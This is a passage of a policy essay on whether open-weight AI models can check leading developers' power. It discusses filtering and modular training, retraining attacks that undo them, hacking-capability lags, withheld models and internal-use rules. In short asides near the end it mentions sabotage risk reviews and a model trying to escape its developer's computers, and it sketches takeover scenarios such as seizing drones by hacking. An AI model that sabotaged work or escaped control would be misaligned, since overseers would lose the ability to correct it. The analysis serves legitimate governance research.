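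The third premise is true only if every ability that could give a decisive advantage belongs in the top left cell.

A model that helps amateurs make pathogens belongs in the top right. A pathogen is a poor tool for taking over a country because it kills supporters as well as opponents. Someone might use it for blackmail, but they would also be at risk if it spread. Withholding the model may still be right because doing so could save many lives. But the public would also lose everything else the model can do, including work that might help people resist a government, such as analysing a new emergency law.

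Many of the abilities that give power are useful only to someone who already has other resources. Surveillance requires cameras or access to messages, so a citizen who downloads the ministry's model still can't read the minister's mail. Military planning requires an army. A model in the bottom left cell therefore may not refute the premise, even though opponents can download it for free and have the same power-giving ability.

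Publishing such a model could make matters worse. A company that sells access can cut off a repressive ministry, but it cannot stop the ministry from using weights it has already downloaded. Open weights would then fail as a check on power even though no misuse threshold had prevented the model's release.

A government and its opponents can use political strategy and persuasion more equally, so publishing a model with these abilities does provide a check on power. If a government uses the model to look for loopholes in the constitution, an opposition party can use the same model to find them first and prepare a lawsuit. The government still has other advantages, such as control of state television.

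Developers could add thresholds for persuasion and strategy, but withholding models that cross them would have the opposite effect from withholding models that help make pathogens. Each additional person who can make a pandemic virus adds to the danger, whereas skill at political strategy may be most dangerous when only one party has it. A developer that withheld a model that excels at strategy but kept using it would be that party, so such a threshold would also have to limit the developer's own use.

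### Thresholds apply to whole models

Even so, if a developer withholds a model's weights because the model crosses a hacking threshold, the public also loses its skill at strategy and persuasion. Forethought thinks that once AI can automate AI research, abilities useful for seizing power may all appear around the same time. It also expects superhuman planning and persuasion to stay out of public hands for a long time.

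For a while, though, a model can be much better at some of these things than at others. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks when it came out in July 2026. A week later, the British and American government institutes that test AI found it far behind them in hacking (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, requires a model to turn a known flaw into a complete working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

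The third premise therefore looks true for hacking. It may also be true for superhuman strategy, if models with that ability are also too good at hacking to publish. It is probably false for surveillance and routine administration, because a model that can summarise patient records can also summarise intercepted letters, and such models are already free to download.

Much of this depends on developers having to publish or withhold a model as a whole. If they could remove the dangerous abilities, they could publish models that excel at everything else, and open models would keep improving at law, politics and economics.

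### Keeping a subject out of the training data

The simplest way to prevent a model from learning something is to remove it from the training data. Casper and colleagues reviewed experiments with such filtering up to early 2026. Two research teams had used it to significantly reduce models' knowledge of biological risks. In one of those experiments, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

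Filtering data seems to last best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. It can also fail because of how a developer carries it out. One team found it ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, although Casper and colleagues caution that results are hard to compare because developers often don't say how much data they removed.

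In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering harder to undo. They trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters from scratch, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They ranked web documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the text. Ordinary training adjusts a model to predict the next word better. After every 50 ordinary steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

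They then simulated an attacker by retraining each model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as a model trained without filtering. The table shows how much text this took, in millions of tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word).

| Method | Smallest model (113 million parameters) | Largest model (1.03 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
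| Filtering individual medical terms | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then "unlearning" after training | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times harder to retrain than filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. Suppression also mainly harmed performance on medicine, as Glarou and Jaggi intended. The largest model's performance fell about a seventh as much on biology questions as on medical ones, though biology is the subject closest to medicine.

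But 2.09 million tokens is only about 20 books' worth of text, which a determined attacker could easily find. Retraining on about one book's worth undid filtering alone. However, predicting medical papers is easier than answering medical questions, and after about 16 million tokens of retraining, the suppressed model was still worse at the questions than the filtered one. So an attacker who undoes the protection, as measured by predicting papers, may not have recovered all the useful knowledge.

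### Training a model with removable parts

AE Studio, a technology company, worked with Anthropic on another approach, which Amodei mentioned in July as a possible way to make open models safer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a large core and several small modules, each meant to hold one kind of dangerous knowledge. The researchers tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language rare enough to stand in for a company's private code.

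Training on ordinary text updates the core. Training on virology papers always updates the virology module but updates the core only about half the time, so the module ends up holding much of the specialised knowledge. After training, the developer can switch the module off for some customers or delete it before publishing the weights.

In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens on the four special subjects. With one subject's module removed, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained with the subject filtered out, and it performed almost normally on everything else. They compared five versions, which took one training run with the modular method and would have taken five with filtering. Because the modules can be removed in any combination, four of them allow 16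 versions.

The modular method did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half the training data, which is closer to what a developer working with trillions of words could expect. Filtering leaves any unlabelled virology paper in the training data, so the model learns from it. In the modular design, unlabelled papers still seem to affect mostly the virology module, because that module has already specialised in virology. With half the labels missing, the filtered model knew as much about the removed subjects as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the modular model.

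Roland and colleagues also retrained the stripped models on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed subject. The modular model resisted this retraining about as well as a filtered one, and much better than a model that had undergone unlearning after training. The attack was modest, and the researchers expect even filtered models to recover some of the missing knowledge when an attacker uses much more data. In the medical experiment, 0.1 million tokens were enough for a filtered model to match an unfiltered one, but the two teams removed different subjects and measured recovery differently.

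Both methods look more promising as models grow. The modular team tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the removed knowledge was harder to recover in the larger ones. But Kimi K3 is about 560 times the size of their largest model. They also did not test the effect of training a finished model further to follow instructions, which might restore or weaken the separation.

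Modular training could increase the number of capable models available to the public, but it would also make it easier for developers to keep the most dangerous abilities for themselves. A developer that filters virology out of its training data needs a second training run to get a model with that knowledge. With modular training, a single run produces both a complete model for the developer and one without virology for the public.

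### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking

Moonshot tried something similar with a model near the frontier. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company's new model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

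It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, which is the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of its own choosing, with the usual protections switched on. Constantin gives the results for K3 and DeepSeek's model as well:

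| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of attacks that failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model still improved on K3 by 47.7 percentage points, about five sixths of the 57.2 points it would have gained otherwise.

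Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a narrower aim than making the model harmless, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By its own figures it succeeded, since the cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking ability moved it from ahead of DeepSeek's open model to behind it. Moonshot also said that closed models available for at least three months were still better at hacking.

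The released model is still very capable. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where testers can stage attacks safely. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on these ranges, although neither model completed the hardest one. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to approved organisations in June. Five months later, anyone with enough hardware could download a model with similar hacking skills, even though its developer had tried to reduce them.

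Filtering from the start might have achieved more. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so any hacking knowledge in K3 carried over. Glarou and Jaggi controlled what their models learned from the start of training, as did the modular team.

### Why hacking is hard to separate from coding

The larger difficulty is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skills. For example, a program might crash when a file contains a name longer than 256 letters. To fix it, a programmer creates such a file to reproduce the crash, works out which memory the extra letters overwrite, and adds a check on the length. An attacker may start with the same first two steps, but then tries to use the overwritten memory to take control of the program.

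A developer can delete articles about attacks from the training data, but it can't remove a model's ability to reproduce a crash and trace its cause without making the model worse at fixing bugs, which is one of the main things customers want from it. Virology depends more on specialised facts that a model rarely needs for other work. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely connected as attacking and defending computers.

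The modular experiment does not settle this either, although cybersecurity was one of its four subjects. The team trained the cybersecurity module on research papers, then removed it and measured how well the model predicted such papers. A model could do badly on that measure and still be good at breaking into computers, because its core could have learned how from ordinary code.

### Which powers a stripped model could still check

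A model without detailed knowledge of virology could help people check most kinds of political and economic power almost as well as a complete one. Journalists could use it to go through leaked accounts, and a union could use it to challenge a new law. A business could switch to it if its AI provider raised prices or cut off access. However, independent researchers would get less help from it in an outbreak.

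Removing hacking ability would do more harm. Someone protecting a newspaper's computers needs to find flaws before an intruder does, and a model that is worse at exploiting flaws will probably be worse at judging which ones matter. A light filter like Moonshot's keeps most of the abilities defenders need, but criminals can use them too. If a developer found a filter strong enough to stop criminals, open models would no longer be much help against a government or company that had kept an unfiltered model.

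Hacking is one of the most direct routes to power on Forethought's list. Once armies rely on autonomous weapons, a group with far better hacking skills than anyone else might take control of some of them and disable others, without persuading any soldiers. An open model excellent at law and politics might help people show that the group was acting illegally, but it could not get the weapons back.

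## Whether an open model a few months behind still checks the leader

Even an open model that keeps most of its hacking skill reaches the public months after the leader had one as good. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on general ability, and recent estimates of the gap in hacking range from four to seven months. A business that wants a second supplier can tolerate this delay. It is more serious if the leader can do something irreversible before anyone catches up.

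### How researchers measure the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by counting the days from the public release of the first closed model that scored at least as well to the publication of the open model's weights. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and keeps the scores comparable over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4, was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score.

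After that, the lag grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Its predecessor, K3, was 95 days behind when Moonshot published it in July and 194 days behind the day before K3.1 Pro came out, although Z.AI had published GLM-5.3 in the meantime. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3.

Open models seem to lag further behind in hacking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index built only from cybersecurity tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) uses this index to place GLM-5.3, then the best open model for hacking, level with the closed models of that spring. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).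 Two closed models had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test that gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) different estimates of the lag in July. On 70 short, single-skill tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. For most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. In December it reported that the gap had broadly held since July.

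### Why the estimates differ

Open models are closer to the leading closed models in some subjects than in others. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026, but its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in working out how to assemble furniture from photographs. In biology, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

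The lag also varies between hacking tasks. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, which tests complete attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Someone who only wants to find flaws might therefore lose almost nothing by using the open model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) notes, however, that Z.AI chose which models to compare.

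Public benchmarks may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the nine with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on the eight with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and a company trying to catch up has more reason to do so. If the secret benchmarks are more accurate, the true lag could be nearly twice what most comparisons suggest.

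Estimates of the lag also depend on which closed model researchers think an open one has matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* pairs DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, with Claude 3 Opus and gets a lag of 9.8 months. SemiAnalysis pairs it with GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so the lag is about seven months.

| Measurement | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
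| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, long attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

It is hard to identify a trend from these estimates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that the lag fell from almost 10 months at the end of 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. In *Prediction*, Dborin forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

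### What the leader has not released

All these comparisons use closed models that somebody outside the company could test. A developer has a model for some time before anyone else can use it, so the public's real distance from the leader is the lag, L, plus the leader's private lead, h. If ability doubles every d months, the leader is ahead by a factor of:

2^((L + h)/d)

Suppose the best open model is 3 months behind the leader's best released model, which is itself 3 months behind the leader's best unreleased model. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the leader is ahead of the open model by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. Comparing only released models would give a factor of about 1.8.

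| Private lead | Leader's advantage with a lag of 3 months | Leader's advantage with a lag of 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 times | 3.5 times |
| 3 months | 3.2 times | 6.2 times |
| 6 months | 5.7 times | 11 times |

Outsiders mostly have to guess at h. Google gave partners its Gemini 4 Argon model on September 30, 2026, and released it to everyone on October 13, so its private lead was at least 13 days. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and the general public did not get a model of that class until June. Both companies had their models before they showed them to partners, so these are minimums. Epoch AI includes Mythos Preview in its cybersecurity comparison, so its figure of six to seven months already contains part of Anthropic's private lead.

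The private lead can also make the measured lag misleading. If the leader stopped releasing models but kept improving them, open models would match the best closed model on sale within a few months. The measured lag would then fall to zero, even though the leader would be at least as far ahead as before. So a shrinking lag is good news only if the leading companies are still releasing their best models.

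### One copy or thousands

Someone who downloads a model gets the same abilities as its developer but not as many machines to run it on. Most people would have to rent hardware to run even one copy of K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer took up to a year to match the frontier. At the current rate of progress, a year's delay is a tenfold gap.

The number of copies someone can run matters most when a single success is enough. In AISI's tests, one long run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of finding a serious flaw in some program. A newspaper with $920 can pay for 20 runs, which give it an 18% chance of finding the flaw (1 − 0.99^20). A company that spends $46,000 gets 1,000 runs and is almost certain to find it with the same model.

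Open models are often much cheaper to run, which makes up for some of this. The same run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so a defender could make about 71 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. But V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network as Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet 4.5, and extra attempts don't help much if the model gets stuck in the same place every time.

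Defenders can also pool their efforts. A thousand newspapers with 20 runs each would together have 20 times as many runs as the company in the example. But they would have to agree on what to look for and share what they found, whereas the company can direct all its copies at one target. How well many small users can check a large company therefore depends on how well they cooperate, which open weights alone don't ensure.

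AI computing power is as unevenly distributed among countries as among companies. Since 2022, 72% of it has gone to the United States, about 10% to China and about 18% to everyone else, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. New capacity is growing about 2.5 times a year, so a country that buys at last year's pace falls behind even if it can download every model.

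Computing power also limits what people can do with an open model. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he once worried that anyone with an open model could become a frontier laboratory. He now thinks people can use such a model but not improve on it, because training takes so much computing power. That makes open weights less dangerous, but it also means that most people who have them cannot close the gap themselves and must wait for the next release from one of the few developers who can.

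### Learning from the leader's answers

Those developers have had some help from the leader through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. Suppose a developer's own model can repair a certain kind of software fault once in 1,000 attempts. Without help, the developer has to generate and check about 1,000 attempts to get one good training example. If the stronger model succeeds half the time, the developer can get one with about two requests.

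Each time the leader sells a better model, its followers get better examples to train on, so distillation can keep them close even if their research is weaker. Distillation is much less useful for overtaking the leader, because the leader's model cannot supply examples of things it cannot do.

American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the late summer of 2026. For about two months afterwards, Chinese developers released little that attracted attention, and some observers concluded that their progress had depended on copying. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, thinks K3.1 Pro refutes this, because Moonshot improved its model while the defences were in place. Moonshot had earlier attributed K3's gains to its own architectural changes. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier at release, compared with 95 days for K3.

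This is decent evidence that Moonshot can make progress without unlimited access to American models, but it doesn't show what would happen if Moonshot had no access at all. Moonshot could have collected the models' answers before the defences were in place or bought them through intermediaries, and the closed models were still on sale.

If the leader withheld a model completely, followers could not learn from its answers. They could still study published research, hire the leader's staff, or distil weaker models that remained on sale. Suppose that without distillation their ability doubled every 5.4 months, while the leader's still doubled every 3.6. In a year they would make as much progress as the leader makes in eight months, so a lag of 3 months would grow to 7. The leader's ability would go from 1.8 to 3.9 times theirs. These figures don't include any private lead.

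Mythos Preview is a partial test of whether followers can catch up with a withheld model, since Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that about five months later GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks on its own. Z.AI apparently didn't need public access to Mythos Preview to achieve this. But OpenAI had made GPT-5.5, which showed a similar jump in hacking ability in AISI's tests, generally available the same month Mythos Preview came out. Catching up may be much harder when every company at the frontier withholds its best model.

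### What a slightly older model is good for

A model three months behind is a good substitute for most work. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and nobody could change it while they were using it. K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 through Moonshot's own service, and Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives their scores on another Artificial Analysis index as 55 and 58. If Anthropic raised its prices or cut off a customer, the customer would not lose much by switching.

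Benchmarks may exaggerate how easily a customer could switch from a leading closed model to an open one. When Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, the best closed models did well at coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. The customer could still manage with an open model, but would notice that it was worse.

Open models also help defend against known attacks. In another Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Criminals could do the same, but defenders could use the model to see which fixes they need to install immediately. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, it also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects.

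Most states and companies may have to build their cyber defences on open models for now, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank. It points out that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models that are best at hacking, and that nobody choosing those organisations can know who will be attacked next.

Alexander makes the best case that a lag can be useful. He estimates that open models trail closed ones by about six months and expects the gap to stay that size. He argues that if open models are going to become dangerous, closed ones will do so first, giving people six months to prepare. AISI likewise treats the lag as preparation time for defenders. This argument depends on the leader being trustworthy and the danger coming from somebody else.

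An open model shows the public what a closed model could do a few months earlier, which can serve as a warning if the leader is dangerous. That is enough to start a debate about harms that develop over years, such as surveillance or job losses. But if the leader keeps a new ability secret and uses it immediately, the public would see the damage before it saw an open model with the same ability.

So many critical software flaws came to light in October 2026 that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites reports that emergency security teams were strained, and thinks this looks like the system working. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro soon afterwards, so governments did not immediately ban open weights in response. The episode suggests that defenders can respond to visible trouble within weeks, but it isn't evidence of how they would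 fare against an attacker who stayed hidden.

### What the leader could do first

In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued prematurely that open models had caught up so far that there was little point in debating access to Mythos. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The abilities that had worried people arrived in GLM-5.3 later that summer.

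So Anthropic and its partners had a head start of about five months. According to Fasano and colleagues, they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software so that developers could repair them. A leader with other intentions could have kept the flaws secret and used them to copy the correspondence of every political party and newspaper whose systems had one. The arrival of GLM-5.3 in August would not have undone the copying.

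A lag can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on how quickly the leader can act and whether others can undo what it does. Someone who wants to win an election needs a year or more. If the leader uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and open models take another three months to catch up, the opposition would have a model as good as the one used to plan the campaign by month six. The leader would have a better one by then, but the opposition only needs a model good enough to expose the plan. Someone who wants to take control of an army's drones might need only one night, and the next open release would come too late.

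Even if nobody deliberately cuts followers off, the lag could also grow because withheld models speed up the leader's research. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could also pull ahead by continually training their models on user feedback. Developers of open models get less of this feedback because people who run a model on their own machines don't have to send anything back.

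### How to find out

The most useful experiment would set models of different ages against each other. AISI's simulated networks currently measure how far an attacker gets without active defenders. Researchers could add a defending team whose model is six months older than the attacker's, then repeat the test with gaps of three and twelve months. If the defenders usually held out with a model six months older, a follower would be able to check a leader that relied on hacking. If they usually lost, current open releases would not be enough, though faster ones might help. The researchers should also give the attacker 100 times as many copies as the defenders, since a leader would probably have that advantage.

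The three-month private lead is a guess. If it were six months, the leader's advantage in the example would rise from 3.2 to 5.7 times. Developers could help measure the lead by publishing the date each model first reached its final level of ability inside the company, even if they did so only after release.

Researchers could learn how much followers depend on the leader by measuring how long they take to match an ability that no outsider can use. If followers still need only four to seven months, something other than distillation is keeping them close. If they need a year or two, a leader can widen the gap by refusing to sell its best model. Measuring the lag at each release on secret questions and long tasks would show whether withholding models is already widening the gap, but only if someone outside the leading companies can also test their unreleased models.

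## What developers do with the models they withhold

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still use the model for research, security or business strategy while nobody outside has anything as good. The fourth premise of the argument against relying on open weights is that developers may do this, and at least two have. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. Anthropic also shared a withheld model with a few dozen organisations so they could repair their software before others could attack it.

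### Rules on internal use

In its April 2026 framework, Meta promises to regularly assess whether its own use of its most advanced models could contribute to a catastrophe. It will rely mainly on monitoring and tests designed around internal use. It will summarise the results for "relevant authorities" in an internal-use risk report, and send faster updates if dangerous abilities improve at an unprecedented rate.

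Meta will provide these summaries "as appropriate", which leaves much of the timing to the company, and it does not promise to publish them. It publishes a preparedness report with each release, including evidence from earlier internal use. But if Meta never released a model, it might never publish a report on it, and the public might not learn that the model existed.

The framework currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An assessment limited to those areas should detect a model that tried to escape from Meta's computers, but it would not need to cover executives using an obedient model to influence an election.

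Meta's employees can report violations of the framework anonymously, and the company promises to protect those who do so in good faith. All reports ultimately reach an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Those two officers also decide on deployments, so they would receive any complaint about their own decisions.

Anthropic describes its policy as "a voluntary framework", and it has invited outsiders to review its internal use of its models since at least 2025. That October, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage, whether staff or customers were using them. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, which excludes a model faithfully helping its owner gain power.

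California's frontier AI transparency law, as passed in 2025, has a similar gap. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. But it defines catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so a company would not have to report using a withheld model to plan a lobbying campaign.

### Mythos Preview and its invited partners

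Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but kept it from the public because it feared a rise in large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks, as Nolan (2026) reported. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, all headquartered in the United States, through a programme called Project Glasswing. They were the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, Apple, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

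Nobody could apply for access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by WaveSpeed, describes access as "invitation-only" and meant for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and another $4 million for groups that secure open-source software, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*. If the first 50 or so organisations had shared the credits equally, each would have received about $2 million worth. Anthropic also said it would share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

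By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, about 200 each. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, which had to meet its requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The benefits spread further when the flaw was in widely used software. If the Linux Foundation's developers use Mythos Preview to repair the Linux kernel, everyone who installs the update is safer. But when JPMorganChase repairs a program that only its own staff use, a rival bank gains nothing and has to look for its own flaws with a weaker model. Criminals may find those flaws first. Anthropic therefore influenced which companies would be safest for the next few months, even though it gave the model away for defence.

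The condition of defensive use applied to the partners. Anthropic's own staff had the same model, and company policy and ordinary law governed how they used it. It would be a crime for an employee to break into somebody's computer with the model, but probably not to find a flaw and tell nobody.

### The June export controls

Two months later the US government took over some of these decisions. Its June 12 order against foreign access led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The restrictions lasted 18 days. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), published by Fox Business on June 30, reports that the administration lifted them after the Commerce Department reviewed its national security concerns.

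Fable 5 returned to general sale, while Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations" after the government approved, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Officials thus had a say in who could use a model that Anthropic had already reserved for vetted partners.

This is good evidence that a government can act against a leading developer within hours. That might reassure people who worry mainly about the power of AI companies, but officials could use the same authority to favour friendly companies or to cut off a foreign government during a dispute.

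An export control also does little to limit a developer's own work with its best model, so officials who want to limit that work need a different rule. The control restricts who else may use the model, and the weights stay on the developer's computers. During those 18 days, Anthropic's customers lost access to the models, but the company did not have to delete them or stop all research with them.

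### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. When someone connects to a bank's website, their computer and the bank's can agree on a secret key even if a stranger records everything they send. To work out the key, the stranger would have to solve one of these problems, which might take longer than the age of the universe. A weakness is a shortcut to solving the problem. A small shortcut may still leave it impossible to solve in practice, but a large one might let someone read private messages or forge a digital signature.

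Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly on December 5 that each had found weaknesses of this kind while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers.

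Official descriptions of the danger differ. On December 2, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The NSA separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both could be true if the flaws are real but still too expensive for most attackers to exploit.

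Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks its researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them helped researchers without putting anyone's messages at risk. But in December, people were still relying on the affected cryptography, which is a sensible reason for secrecy.

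The Rupture Brief also argues that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. This secrecy gives them an advantage even without further use of a model, because anyone who knows a weakness can exploit it or sell it. The NSA is an unusual recipient because it both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones. Even if it wants American companies to fix a weakness quickly, it could use that weakness to read other countries' messages in the meantime.

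This kind of advantage can last longer than a software flaw. A company can repair a faulty program with one update, but replacing a widely used form of cryptography means changing many programs and devices. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own deadline by several years and still expect to finish only in the first half of 2027. New cryptography also cannot protect messages recorded earlier, so a state that has stored years of encrypted traffic could read that traffic once it had a practical shortcut.

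An open-weight model with the same mathematical ability would end the secrecy by letting researchers everywhere find the weaknesses and judge how serious they are, but criminals could do the same. The two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that a third developer might make them too. The companies point out that there are also laboratories outside America. If open models reach this level in six months or so, organisations that take years to switch will be exposed.

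### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

Withheld models can also help a developer build better models. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the most detailed outside study of this effect. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

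METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR estimated an overall speedup of about 2 for well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

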